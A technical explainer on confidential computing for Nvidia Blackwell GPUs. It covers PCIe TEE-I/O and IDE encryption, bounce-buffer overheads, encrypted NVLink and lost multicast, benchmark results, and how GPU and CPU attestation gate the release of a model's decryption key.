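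The header remains readable because any switch on the path needs it to deliver the packet. Someone with a probe on the link could therefore see the addresses and sizes of transfers, though not their contents. Host software couldn't observe the link this way, but it can still detect when the CVM uses the device.

Once an IDE stream is set up, the CPU's PCIe port encrypts every packet sent to the GPU's address range, including packets from the hypervisor, so encryption alone doesn't keep the host out. IDE therefore marks each packet with a "T bit", which shows whether it belongs to the TEE. The CPU sets this bit only when a request comes through a CVM's private memory map, which the hypervisor can't use. The GPU rejects any packet addressed to registers assigned to a CVM if the bit isn't set.

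A running device also sets the T bit on its requests for the CVM's memory. The CPU's port decrypts each request and passes it to the IOMMU, which translates addresses for devices. Intel's IOMMU then looks up the request in tables that only the TDX Module can change. AMD's IOMMU uses a table that the Secure Processor controls to identify which CVM the device belongs to, then makes the same page-ownership check that the CPU makes for its own memory accesses.

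Many servers have PCIe switches between the CPU and the GPUs. IDE's link mode protects traffic only from one port to the next, so a switch in the middle would have to be trusted. For TDISP devices, Intel requires selective mode, which encrypts traffic all the way from the CPU's port to the device, so the switch forwards packets without having the keys. The switch must still support forwarding IDE packets, which Nertney and Mandakolathur list as a requirement for TEE-I/O. An older switch could prevent a customer from using TEE-I/O even if the CPU and GPU support it.

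### One transfer, with and without the bounce buffer

Suppose a CVM sends a block of model weights to the GPU using TEE-I/O. The driver gives the GPU the block's address, and the GPU requests the data with the T bit set. After the IOMMU approves the request, the CPU's memory controller fetches the block and decrypts it with the CVM's memory key. The CPU's PCIe port encrypts it again for the link. The GPU's port decrypts it, and the GPU writes it to HBM.

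When the GPU returns a result, its port encrypts the data and the CPU's port decrypts it. The memory controller then encrypts it with the CVM's key and stores it in private memory. CPU software sets up the transfer and is notified when it finishes, but never handles the data in between.

| | Bounce buffer | TEE-I/O |
|---|---|---|
| Extra copies in host memory, each way | 1 | 0 |
| Link encryptions and decryptions, each way | 1 of each | 1 of each |
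| What does the CPU's share | Software on a core | Hardware in the PCIe port |
| What does the GPU's share | Copy engine | Hardware in the PCIe port |
| CPU software's work | Grows with the amount of data | Mostly preparing the request |

TEE-I/O encrypts data for the link as many times as the bounce-buffer design does, so its advantage comes from avoiding the extra copy and moving the CPU's share of that encryption into hardware. Both designs need the CPU's memory encryption.

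The B200 measurements by Asad and Grunseid allow a rough estimate of the gain. A 64 MB transfer through the bounce buffer took about 7 milliseconds, during which the encryption library used 77% of a CPU core. At the 51.6 GB/s they measured with confidential mode off, the same transfer would take about 1.2 milliseconds. IDE would add about 5% to the data sent if each packet carried 256 bytes and its own 12-byte tag. TEE-I/O could therefore make large transfers more than five times as fast, provided the hardware can encrypt at the full speed of the link.

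### Which costs would remain

TEE-I/O should also keep the small read-back after every token from blocking the CPU. The GPU could write the token straight to private memory, so the copy function wouldn't have to wait for software to decrypt it. Pinned memory would become useful again because the GPU could fetch from it directly.

TEE-I/O's effect on kernel launches is less clear. A GPU with access to private memory could read its command queue there, so the driver wouldn't need to encrypt each command and stage it in a buffer. But Verma and Drean found that most of the extra launch time came from set-up before the encryption. That set-up could disappear with TEE-I/O if Nvidia's driver does it only because of the bounce buffer. If the GPU's firmware does it for other reasons, the delay would remain until Nvidia changed the firmware.

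The most certain benefit of TEE-I/O is higher bandwidth between the CPU and GPU. However, according to NVIDIA, the delay in submitting work often slows inference more than the reduced bandwidth does.

TEE-I/O wouldn't directly benefit NVLink traffic, because that traffic doesn't cross PCIe. Verma and Drean measured an extra 10 to 15 microseconds for each small exchange between Blackwell GPUs and attributed the delay to firmware. They saw a similar delay on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt NVLink, so faster encryption probably wouldn't remove it.

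The gain would also depend on the customer's software. In most of Asad and Grunseid's tests of a patched inference program on one B200, confidential mode reduced throughput by less than 1%, which leaves TEE-I/O little to improve. With an unpatched program and a different model, the loss was 34% to 39%. TEE-I/O would help most with unpatched programs, with loading models, and with workloads that keep part of a model in CPU memory and move it to the GPU as needed. It could also spare developers from writing special versions of their programs for confidential mode.

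In Intel's first version of TDX Connect, traffic between two trusted devices had to pass through the CPU, which limited the benefit of exchanging data between a network card and a GPU. The hypervisor also had to detach trusted devices before moving a running CVM to another server.

### How far support has come

A capable GPU is only one of the parts that TEE-I/O needs, and the others have become ready at different times.

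In early 2025, Intel's *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6*, by AnandP, said that many Xeon 6 processors had the hardware needed for TEE-I/O. Intel expected operating systems and devices to add support later that year, and said that Nvidia "plans to support TEE-IO on its Blackwell platform". Asad and Grunseid's server had Xeon 6 processors, so the CPU was probably not the reason they had to use bounce buffers.

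The Nvidia driver is a more likely reason. Nvidia's notes for driver 580 list no TEE-I/O mode for any GPU, and both independent studies, published in June 2026, still used bounce buffers with a newer driver. Asad and Grunseid wrote that TDISP needed hardware and driver support "not yet shipping on this stack".

Linux, which runs on the host and in the CVM in all these tests, has been adding support gradually. In a set of patches from AMD, Kardashevskiy (2026), in *Implement SEV-TIO PCIe TDISP*, lists four phases:

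1. Encrypt the PCIe link with IDE.
2. Let the host lock a device and the CVM accept it.
3. Give the device and the CVM direct access to each other's private memory.
4. Let the CVM check the device's certificates and measurements.

The bounce buffer can't be removed until phase 3. Attestation comes last in this plan, so a system that implemented only the first three phases would give a device access to the CVM's memory without giving the customer the standard means of verifying that device.

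AMD's code for phase 1 was part of *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* (2025), a request to add the shared framework to Linux 6.19. The request was merged on December 6, 2025 (pr-tracker-bot, 2025), and Linux 6.19 was released on February 8, 2026 (KernelNewbies, 2026). The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* describes link encryption as useful by itself because it may stop an interposer from capturing plaintext. Link encryption adds little secrecy for a GPU already in confidential mode, since Nvidia's software encrypts the data before it reaches the link. Kardashevskiy submitted the patches for phase 2 later in February 2026.

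Intel's code was behind AMD's. In March 2026, Xu submitted a second version of the phase 1 patches, *PCIe Link Encryption Establishment via TDX platform services* (2026), and called the plan to get them into Linux 7.1 "quite aggressive". In May, a kernel maintainer accepted a patch by Gao (2026) that gives Linux a common place to manage its interactions with the TDX Module. The biggest change in the June pull request for Intel's TDX code, *x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1* (2026), was the ability to update that module without rebooting.

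By the start of December 2026, OpenNET's *Latest Linux kernel releases* (2026) listed version 7.3.7 as stable. It is unclear whether that version includes phase 3 for either company's processors. Cloud providers wouldn't necessarily have to wait for a stable release with phase 3, because they can run their own modified kernels, and Nvidia's notes for driver 580 already called for one on Intel hosts.

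Cloud offerings are at an early stage too. Intel's 2025 announcement quotes Microsoft's commitment to TDX Connect in future Azure machines, but describes the work as "in early development" and gives no date.

There appears to be no public measurement of a Blackwell GPU with TEE-I/O enabled. Nvidia's 2026 benchmark used the same driver as the independent studies, and its host ran Linux 6.17, which predates the standard kernel's link encryption code. Nvidia also lists reduced bandwidth between CPU and GPU among the costs and doesn't mention TEE-I/O. The benchmark therefore almost certainly measured bounce buffers with patched software, a setup customers can use now. Nvidia's launch claims about TEE-I/O describe what the chip can do when the rest of the system supports it. A driver released after June 2026 may have changed this, but customers should ask for proof that TEE-I/O works on the whole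 server before they count on its speed.

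## Encrypted NVLink between GPUs

Large models need several GPUs because their weights don't fit in the memory of one. The 397 billion weights of the language model Qwen3.5 397B take up about 397 GB at one byte each, while a B200 has 183 GB of usable memory. The server also needs room for the KV cache, so four B200s are a practical minimum.

The usual way to divide a model is tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across the GPUs. A layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. With two GPUs, each holds half of the matrix and multiplies it by the matching half of the input:

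*xW = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂*

Each GPU's product is as long as the final answer but contains only part of the sum. The GPUs therefore exchange their partial results and add them, so every GPU has the total. Verma and Drean explain that this operation, called an all-reduce, happens twice in every layer, once after the attention block and once after the block that follows it.

During an all-reduce, the GPUs send partial results over NVLink, but not the weights themselves. They compute these results from the customer's prompt and the model's weights, so a plaintext copy could reveal something about both. In a model whose layers pass on 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, each partial result takes up 16 KB per token. Decode for 32 users at once therefore produces messages of about half a megabyte, for which latency matters most, while prefill for one prompt of 8,192 tokens produces messages of 128 MB, for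 which bandwidth matters most.

### Hopper's Protected PCIe

Hopper's confidential mode originally allowed only one GPU per CVM, which ruled out models of this size. A confidential GPU can't read another GPU's protected memory. Gu and colleagues explain that to send data securely, the sending GPU would have to encrypt it and write it to a staging buffer first.

Nvidia avoided this work with a separate mode called Protected PCIe. The operator assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them, to a single CVM. The CPU and GPUs still exchange encrypted data through the bounce buffer, but the GPUs exchange plaintext with each other. When it announced the mode, Nvidia said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance.

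Protected PCIe requires that no other customer's GPU be connected to the switches, so a CVM's data has no legitimate route to another customer. The switches handle plaintext, so the customer has to trust them. Nvidia extended attestation to cover the switches as well as the GPUs, so an operator who installed unapproved switch firmware would risk detection.

Attestation doesn't protect against someone who taps the links. Gu and colleagues consider attackers who intercept traffic at the switches or along the NVLinks and might read or alter the data. Protected PCIe also wastes GPUs on smaller jobs, because a customer who needs two GPUs in one CVM has to take all eight.

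### What Blackwell changes

Blackwell encrypts traffic between GPUs in hardware. According to a reply to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* on Nvidia's developer forum, NVLink has its own cryptographic hardware, which runs at or near the full speed of the link. A CVM can have up to eight GPUs. The switches between them carry only ciphertext, so the customer no longer has to trust the switches with the data.

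Encrypting NVLink traffic protects the customer's data from a probe on the connection and from malicious switch firmware, and makes misrouted traffic unreadable to whoever receives it. If NVLink uses AES-GCM like the GPU's other links, as Nertney and Mandakolathur imply, the receiving GPU also detects altered or replayed messages. Encryption doesn't hide when the GPUs communicate or how much they send.

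Driver 580 didn't support this on Blackwell, but a user on the same forum confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with full NVLink encryption on driver 590.

Encryption also lets several customers share one server. On an eight-GPU B300 system, *The Serialized Bridge* lists 15 possible partitions: one with eight GPUs, two with four, four with two and eight with one. Starting or stopping a partition took 10 to 20 seconds. When two CVMs ran at the same time with two GPUs each, each CVM saw only its own GPUs. Data moved between the two GPUs in a CVM at 510 GB/s, about 50 times the rate that Asad and Grunseid measured through the bounce buffer.

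Partitions make customers depend on the operator in a new way. Under Protected PCIe, the switches belong to the CVM. On the B300, the operator's Fabric Manager software programs the switches before the CVM starts, and the customer can't verify that software or the routing tables it sets. *The Serialized Bridge* therefore says that customers with several GPUs still have to trust the host's control software.

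The risk depends on how the GPUs agree on their NVLink keys. If each GPU first verifies the identity of the others, a dishonest operator can disrupt the traffic but can't read it. If the operator's software can influence which GPUs receive the keys, it might be able to add an unauthorized GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that Blackwell encrypts the NVLink path but don't explain how it sets up the keys, so customers have to trust this part of the design.

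### The cost of an exchange

Asad and Grunseid measured NVLink on four B200s. The losses below follow from their raw figures:

| Test | Mode off | Mode on | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by copy engine | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | 12% |
| Write by copy engine | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | 11% |
| Write in both directions by copy engine | 18,471 GB/s | 16,411 GB/s | 11% |
| Read by compute units | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | 18% |
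| Write by compute units | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | 18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% |
| All-to-all (each GPU sends different data to every other) | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% |
| Delay of a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 10.8 µs added |

Asad and Grunseid list a 10% loss for both all-reduce and all-to-all, which doesn't match their own bandwidth figures. They attribute the supposedly lower loss to these operations overlapping their transfers, which hides some of the overhead. The corrected figures give little support for this explanation, since a 16% loss is close to the 18% they measured for copies by the compute units. Some of the 16% may also come from losing multicast, a switch function, if the run with confidential mode off used it.

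The copy rates in the first five rows exceed the 3,600 GB/s that four GPUs could reach together, since NVLink carries up to 900 GB/s per GPU in each direction. The rates are probably sums over the 12 possible pairs of sender and receiver. If so, a copy-engine read averaged about 764 GB/s per pair with confidential mode off and 673 GB/s with it on. The percentages are the same whether or not the rates are sums.

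The added delay slows small messages far more than the lost bandwidth does. At 673 GB/s, the data in a 16 KB message would take about 0.02 µs to cross the link, but confidential mode adds about 11 µs. By these figures, the lost bandwidth adds more time than the delay only for messages larger than roughly 60 MB, and decode messages are much smaller than that.

Encryption can't be the main cause of this delay, because Hopper sends the same traffic in plaintext and is slowed almost as much. Verma and Drean measured an extra 9 to 13 µs on Hopper and 10 to 15 µs on Blackwell, and they suspect the firmware on both.

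Even the bandwidth loss may be only partly due to encryption. For large transfers, Blackwell kept 89% of its normal bandwidth and Hopper kept 94%. If Blackwell has the same unexplained 6% loss as Hopper, encryption accounts for about half of Blackwell's 11% loss. This is a rough estimate because the two generations have different links, but it suggests Nvidia's encryption hardware does run at nearly full speed.

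A model with 60 layers and two all-reduces per layer performs 120 all-reduces in each decode step. If each one takes 10 to 15 µs longer and none of that delay overlaps with other work, the step takes an extra 1.2 to 1.8 milliseconds. Nvidia could reduce the delay with better firmware, but customers can do little except use fewer all-reduces.

### Why the switch can no longer do arithmetic

Besides forwarding data, an NVSwitch can normally copy one GPU's message to several others (multicast) and add numbers from several GPUs as they pass through. Nvidia calls this combined feature NVLink SHARP. Hopper's switches can do this in confidential mode because they handle plaintext and the customer trusts them.

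Suppose four GPUs each have a partial result of four numbers:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| GPU B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| GPU C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPU D | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 |

Without help from the switch, the GPUs can pass numbers around a ring. A sends its 1 to B, which adds 5 and sends 6 to C. C adds 1 and sends 7 to D, which adds 3 and has the first total, 10. The other columns start at B, C and D, so all four GPUs stay busy. After three steps each GPU has one total, and passing the totals around takes three more, so each GPU sends six numbers in six steps.

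With the switch's help, the operation takes two steps. First, the switch adds the four numbers in each column and gives each GPU one total. Each GPU then sends its total once, and the switch copies it to the other three. According to NVIDIA's *3x Faster AllReduce with NVSwitch and TensorRT-LLM MultiShot*, the ring needs 2*N* − 2 steps for *N* GPUs, or 14 for eight GPUs, while multicast needs two for any number of GPUs. The ring also uses the GPUs' compute units for additions that the switch could do.

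With Blackwell's NVLink encryption on, the switch can't add data from several GPUs or send copies of the same data to several GPUs. Adding two AES-GCM ciphertexts doesn't produce the ciphertext of the sum, so the switch would need the keys to do the arithmetic. Copying ciphertext would be possible in principle, but every receiving GPU would need the same key and IV to decrypt it. Nvidia instead turns multicast off in confidential mode, and the GPUs communicate in pairs.

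Instead of using a ring, each GPU can send its partial results directly to all the others and add what it receives, which takes fewer steps but sends more data. Asad and Grunseid report that the custom all-reduce in their version of SGLang worked in confidential mode with its algorithm unchanged. This program therefore didn't have to go back to the slower general-purpose library when it lost multicast.

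Software can still run more slowly than necessary when multicast is unavailable. FlashInfer, a library of GPU functions for language models, has a function that combines an all-reduce with the normalization step after it. This function originally required a workspace in multicast memory, so without multicast, SGLang fell back to separate, slower functions, even though much of the combined function didn't depend on it. Nvidia's patch replaces that workspace with ordinary shared GPU memory so that the combined function can run.

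### The reported 61% slowdown

gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported* blames the loss of multicast for a much larger slowdown. This AI-generated article says that SGLang lost 61% of its performance when it ran Qwen3.5 397B in confidential mode. It traces the figure to a GitHub ticket by the cloud company Verda, which the research firm SemiAnalysis publicized. The article doesn't state which Blackwell GPU Verda used, how many GPUs the model ran on, or how many requests the server handled at once. It also leaves open whether "performance" means throughput or delay.

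According to the article, the slowdown is permanent because Nvidia can't patch a hardware limitation. Later tests of the same model contradict this. Nvidia ran the model on B300s with patches to SGLang and FlashInfer and lost at most 7.5% of throughput. Asad and Grunseid ran it on eight B200s with a patched SGLang and lost between 1.9% and 11.1%, depending on prompt length. Multicast was still off in both studies, so the lack of multicast alone can't cause a 61% loss on every system.

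The patches also fix problems unrelated to NVLink. One moves the read-back of each new token to a separate CPU thread, and another corrects the timing that the software uses to choose the fastest GPU functions. Multicast may therefore be only one of several causes of Verda's slowdown.

Neither study shows exactly how much of the 61% the patches recovered. Asad and Grunseid divided the model in a way that avoids all-reduces in the attention blocks, which makes multicast less important. Nvidia ran its comparison without SGLang's symmetric memory option, which can speed up exchanges between GPUs. A server without confidential mode could have used it, so Nvidia's baseline may have been slower than it could have been, and the true loss somewhat larger than 7.5%.

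The patches nevertheless seem very likely to have fixed most of the problem. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the central patch, the separate thread for the read-back, wasn't yet standard in the main inference programs. A customer using an unmodified version could still see a large slowdown.

### Beyond one server

Eight B200s together have about 1,460 GB of usable memory, which is enough to run most large models. Training the largest models takes many servers, and some inference systems also spread their work across servers. One common arrangement runs prefill on one group of GPUs, then sends the KV cache to another group for decode.

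These systems rely on RDMA, which lets a network card transfer data without involving the CPU. Nvidia's version, GPUDirect RDMA, connects the network card directly to GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks it entirely. The data instead has to go from the GPU to its own CPU, across the network to the other CPU and then to the other GPU, passing through a bounce buffer on each server. The two GPUs have different session keys, so the CVMs also have to decrypt and re-encrypt the data.

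At the 10 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured for large transfers, a 1.1 GiB KV cache would take about 0.12 seconds to leave one GPU and another 0.12 seconds to enter the other. A 400-gigabit network card with direct access could move the same data in about 0.024 seconds. Using several GPUs in parallel or overlapping the stages would narrow the gap. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure transfers between servers, so the actual delay is uncertain. TEE-I/O could remove the detour if both the GPU and the network card supported it.

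Nvidia's larger Blackwell systems connect more GPUs with NVLink instead of a network. The GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 Nvidia Grace CPUs, doesn't appear to support confidential mode, although it would be well suited to a larger confidential system.

The main obstacle to confidential mode on the GB200 is its Grace CPU, because the mode needs Intel TDX or AMD SEV and Grace has neither. Nvidia's product lists are consistent with this. The *Release Notes* for its confidential container software include the HGX B200 and the RTX PRO 6000, and the 1.1.0 edition adds the HGX B300. Nvidia also lists multicast among the features of the GB200 rack, which is consistent with a system that sends its NVLink traffic in plaintext.

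Server makers' marketing can give a different impression. The title of Supermicro's *Secure AI* pairs "NVIDIA Confidential Computing" with the GB300 NVL72, a later rack that also uses Grace CPUs. Nvidia's requirements are better evidence, and a buyer should ask for a valid attestation report from the rack before relying on Supermicro's description.

Nvidia says its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area from eight GPUs to all 72. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin as a supported platform alongside Blackwell and Hopper. That listing alone doesn't establish support for the NVL72, because Blackwell is also listed and its Grace-based racks aren't supported. The new rack's Vera CPU would have to provide the CVM that Grace can't.

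Multicast would also matter more with 72 GPUs. A simple ring needs 142 steps for an all-reduce across 72 GPUs, compared with 14 across eight. Software could use a better method than a ring, but the GPUs would still have to do all the additions themselves. Nvidia could restore multicast by giving the switches the keys, but customers would then have to trust the switches, as they do with Hopper.

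## Attestation: how a GPU proves what it is

Encrypting the links protects the customer only if the device at the other end is a genuine Nvidia GPU with sound firmware. The GPU therefore has to supply evidence that the operator couldn't forge.

The verifier is the party that checks this evidence. Gu and colleagues traced the process on an H100. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the steps, software and results are identical for a single Blackwell GPU.

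### One attestation from start to finish

The verifier first picks a random number, called a nonce, which the GPU must include in its signed report. An operator who saved a good report last month can't reuse it, because it contains a different nonce.

The GPU's measurements are cryptographic hashes, short values that change if any of the measured data changes. An H100 report has room for 64 of them, each covering a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A separate block lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the card).

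The GPU then signs the report. Nvidia burns a unique secret into each chip at manufacture, and according to NVIDIA, the chip never exposes it to software, firmware or the host. The GPU doesn't use this device identity key to sign reports. Instead, it combines the fused secret *s* with certain firmware measurements *m* to derive a second key:

*attestation key = F(s, m)*

Different firmware produces a different attestation key. An attacker who steals the key through a flaw in old firmware, but doesn't get the fused secret, can't use that key to sign reports for newer firmware. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the verifier checks that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report.

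A certificate is a signed statement about who holds a key. The verifier follows a chain of five, in which each certificate's key signs the one above it:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | The key that signs reports |
| Device identity | GPU | This particular GPU |
| Provisioner | Driver | The Nvidia authority that certifies GPUs |
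| Model | Driver | Presumably the GPU model |
| Root | Verifier's own copy | Nvidia's root authority |

The driver supplies a root certificate too, but the verifier replaces it. Otherwise, a malicious driver could supply a complete chain that ended in the attacker's own root.

The verifier also checks with an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates have been revoked. This request has its own nonce because the host carries the network traffic and could otherwise replay an answer from before a revocation. Intel (2026) publishes a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs whose certificates expire on December 31, 9999. Because such certificates effectively never expire, Nvidia would have to revoke a GPU's certificate if someone extracted the GPU's fused key.

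Finally, the verifier downloads two reference integrity manifests, one for the driver version and one for the VBIOS version. These are signed files in which Nvidia lists the acceptable measurements. The verifier checks their signatures and certificates, then compares the listed values with the GPU's measurements, and the GPU passes if everything matches.

A GPU can pass attestation with old firmware that has a known flaw, because the verifier fetches the manifest for whatever version the GPU has and that manifest may still be valid. A customer who wants to prevent rollback should also require a minimum version. Until December 2024, Nvidia's remote service also accepted manifests whose certificates were on hold, the status that marks a pre-release driver. NVIDIA's *Releases* (2025) records that customers now have to opt in to accepting them.

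A GPU can fail attestation without being attacked. Nvidia permanently disabled faulty memory channels on some Hopper GPUs, which changed the GPUs' measurements, and warned that they could fail attestation with drivers older than 550.127.05. An operator might use this advisory to excuse a real failure, so the customer should update the driver and test again rather than accept the failed result.

### What the GPU's report covers

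NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every field in the verifier's result. Most of them record whether an individual check succeeded. Together with the measurements, they answer some of a customer's questions but not others:

| Question | Evidence from the GPU |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Nvidia GPU, and which one? | Certificates, model and unique ID |
| Which firmware does it run? | Versions and hashes |
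| Is secure boot on and debugging off? | One field for each |
| Is confidential mode on? | No separate field; apparently part of the measured settings |
| Is the kernel driver unmodified? | None |
| Which program or AI model is running? | None |
| Which CVM uses the GPU? | None |
| Where is the GPU? | None |

The entry for confidential mode is partly an inference. The measurements cover settings as well as firmware, and attestation fails in devtools mode, so the mode must affect the result somehow.

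The missing driver check is easy to overlook because one of the manifests is called the driver manifest. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user loaded a modified kernel driver and found that the GPU still passed attestation. According to a reply, the manifest covers the firmware the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself. The driver negotiates the session keys, so a malicious driver could give them to the host.

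Attestation is usually a one-time check at startup. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the hardware prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset, so the firmware evidence stays valid for the whole session. But if Nvidia revokes a certificate during that time, the customer won't find out until the next attestation.

### What the CPU's report adds

Evidence about the driver and the program has to come from the CPU. On an Intel server, the TDX Module hashes the CVM's initial contents when it creates the machine. Four further registers record what the CVM loads later. Software can't set these registers directly. It can only add the hash *d* of another component to the existing value *R*:

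*R_new = SHA-384(R_old ‖ d)*

The final value depends on every component and the order in which they were added, so a malicious program can't erase the record of its own loading. The CPU includes these values in its signed report.

The image's builder can extend the measurements to the driver with dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each block read from a disk against one root hash. If the measured startup files contain that root hash, the measurements cover everything on the disk. The same method can identify an AI model if the measured program only loads weights with the correct hash. It is harder to provide evidence of what the program then computes.

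A hash identifies an image but doesn't show what the image does. The company that built the image knows what it contains, but a customer who sends prompts to that company's CVM may not. The company can publish the source code, but a customer who compiles it may get a different hash, because builds of the same source often differ in details such as timestamps. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone can compile the source and check that the result has the hash in the CPU's report.

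Few customers will compile a whole system image themselves, but a public log lets the rest benefit from those who do. The company adds the hash of every release to a list that it can't later edit without being noticed, and the customer's software rejects any image that isn't on the list. The company could still publish a malicious image, but outsiders would have a chance to find it. The company also couldn't secretly give one customer a special version.

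These methods don't help much with the GPU's own firmware, most of which is closed. A matching manifest shows that Nvidia approved the firmware, but outsiders can't rebuild it from source to see what it does.

### Who checks the evidence

Customers can send the GPU's report to Nvidia, check it themselves, or use a service that checks the CPU as well:

| | Nvidia's remote service | Local verifier | Intel Trust Authority |
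|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the GPU | Nvidia | Whoever runs the verifier | Nvidia, or a local verifier at Intel's service |
| Who checks the CPU | A separate verifier | A separate verifier | Intel |
| Who supplies manifests and revocation data | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Whom the customer trusts to report the result honestly | Nvidia | Whoever controls the verifier's machine | Intel, and usually Nvidia |

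Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service returns a signed token, a short file containing the attestation result. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service, it runs in its own attested enclave. Nvidia collects the requester's IP address and the GPU's unique identity.

The title of Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* ranks NRAS above the alternatives. Using NRAS is safer than running the verifier inside a CVM that nobody else has checked, since an attacker who controls that CVM can report any result. A model owner who runs the verifier on their own computer avoids this problem without trusting Nvidia's service, but still has to trust Nvidia to certify the GPUs and publish honest manifests.

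Nvidia says its remote service checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements. But according to Intel's documentation, Intel checks the CPU and forwards only the GPU evidence to Nvidia. Intel's version is more likely to be right, because Nvidia's own list of GPU results contains no CPU measurements. A customer shouldn't treat a token from Nvidia as evidence about the confidential VM.

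Intel Trust Authority puts both results in one token. Anyone who relies on TDX already has to trust Intel's hardware and signing keys, so using this service requires less new trust than it may seem to. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel won't issue a combined token. Intel's local verifier avoids the call to the remote service but still relies on Nvidia for manifests and certificate status, so a long outage at Nvidia could prevent customers from starting new sessions with any of these methods.

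Nvidia announced that its verification, manifest and revocation services would require an account key from August 15, 2025. This could give it some control over who uses attestation by letting it refuse particular customers. In its June 2026 documentation, Intel still treats the key as optional for the remote service but warns that requests without one may be slowed or interrupted.

### Releasing a model's decryption key

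Suppose an AI company wants to run its model on eight rented B200s. It stores the encrypted weights on the operator's disks and keeps the decryption key. It also builds the CVM image, so it knows what the measurements should be.

A program called a broker holds the key and decides when to release it. NVIDIA recommends an existing one, Trustee, for its confidential container software, and says to run it in a trusted environment. The broker shouldn't run on the operator's ordinary servers, because the operator could simply take the key. In this example, the broker relies on Intel Trust Authority:

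| Step | What happens | What the owner checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Challenge | The broker sends the CVM a nonce | The nonce is new |
| 2. Evidence | The CVM creates a key pair, gets a CPU report containing a hash of the nonce and its public key, and collects eight GPU reports | Nothing yet |
| 3. Verification | Intel checks the CPU report, Nvidia checks the GPU reports, and Intel issues a token | Intel's signature and the expiry time |
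| 4. CVM policy | The broker reads the CPU results | The nonce, public key and image measurements are correct; debugging is off; security updates are current |
| 5. GPU policy | The broker reads the GPU results | All eight GPUs passed, with different IDs, acceptable versions, secure boot on and debugging off |
| 6. Release | The broker encrypts the model's key with the CVM's public key and sends it | Every earlier check succeeded |

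Only the CVM has the private key that can decrypt the broker's message. If the CPU's report didn't include the CVM's public key, the operator could substitute their own and receive the model's key after an otherwise valid attestation.

Intel's examples also show how an owner could write a policy that is too weak. In one, both GPUs pass, but the CPU's security status is "OutOfDate" and the token lists six security advisories for the CPU. Intel issues the token anyway and leaves the decision to the customer. A broker that checked only the overall GPU result would release the key to this server.

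Intel's sample policies check every GPU in the token but don't count them, so a token for one good GPU would satisfy most of these policies. An owner who expects eight GPUs has to require eight entries and check that no two describe the same GPU.

In another of Intel's examples, one of two GPUs passes attestation and the other fails because its firmware doesn't match the manifest. Intel suggests the customer could take the failed GPU out of service. In the eight-GPU example, if one GPU fails, the broker should withhold the key until the operator replaces that GPU and the CVM attests again. Otherwise, with tensor parallelism, the failed GPU would receive about an eighth of the weights.

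Once the CVM has the key, the owner can't reliably take it back. A later revocation or policy change can stop the next key release, but the owner has to trust the running image to protect or delete the key it already has.

### How the CPU and GPU reports are connected

A single token can contain two valid reports that don't belong together. Nonces from the same challenge show that both reports are recent, but not that they came from the same server. The GPU's report also doesn't identify the CVM that uses the GPU.

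The software inside the CVM connects the GPU report to the GPU doing the work. During SPDM's key exchange, the GPU signs the messages, so an unmodified driver can confirm that it shares its session keys with the GPU whose certificates it checked. The CPU's report then lets the owner confirm that the CVM image contains an unmodified driver. The modified driver in the forum thread matters because nothing reliably connects the GPU report to the working GPU if the owner doesn't check that image.

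The connection also fails if an attacker gains control of the CVM or can forge the CPU's report. The attacker could then present a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere while sending the weights to an unprotected one. In a talk about Nvidia's attestation systems, Nertney and Gilson (2026) said that one of the challenges they had faced was binding separate components together to prevent such relay and substitution attacks.

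The CVM could include a hash of all the GPU reports in its own CPU report. This would stop the operator from swapping GPU reports on their way to the owner, but wouldn't help against a malicious CVM. TEE-I/O should tie the GPUs to the CVM more strongly because the TDX Module, rather than the driver, opens the SPDM session and controls which device can reach the CVM's memory.

### From one Hopper GPU to a rack

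Nvidia launched its remote attestation service in July 2023 with support for the H100. It added early support for checking several GPUs and switches together in August 2024, and support for Blackwell in January 2025. Later that year, it split some of the combined results into separate fields so that customers could see which check had failed.

Under Hopper's Protected PCIe, the customer must also check the four NVSwitches. According to NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims*, a switch's report covers much the same things as a GPU's, including identity, firmware and debug status. Optional fields list the connections between switches and GPUs. The GPU reports can contain corresponding lists, so a verifier can check whether the two sets match.

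On Blackwell, NVLink encryption keeps the data secret even when the switches are not attested. Intel's sample tokens for Blackwell contain only GPU reports and omit the optional connection lists. A customer who receives such a token can confirm that each GPU is genuine, but can't tell how the operator's Fabric Manager has connected them. According to NVIDIA's *Releases* (2026), the company's verification tools began supporting Blackwell's multi-GPU mode in October 2025, shortly before the driver did.

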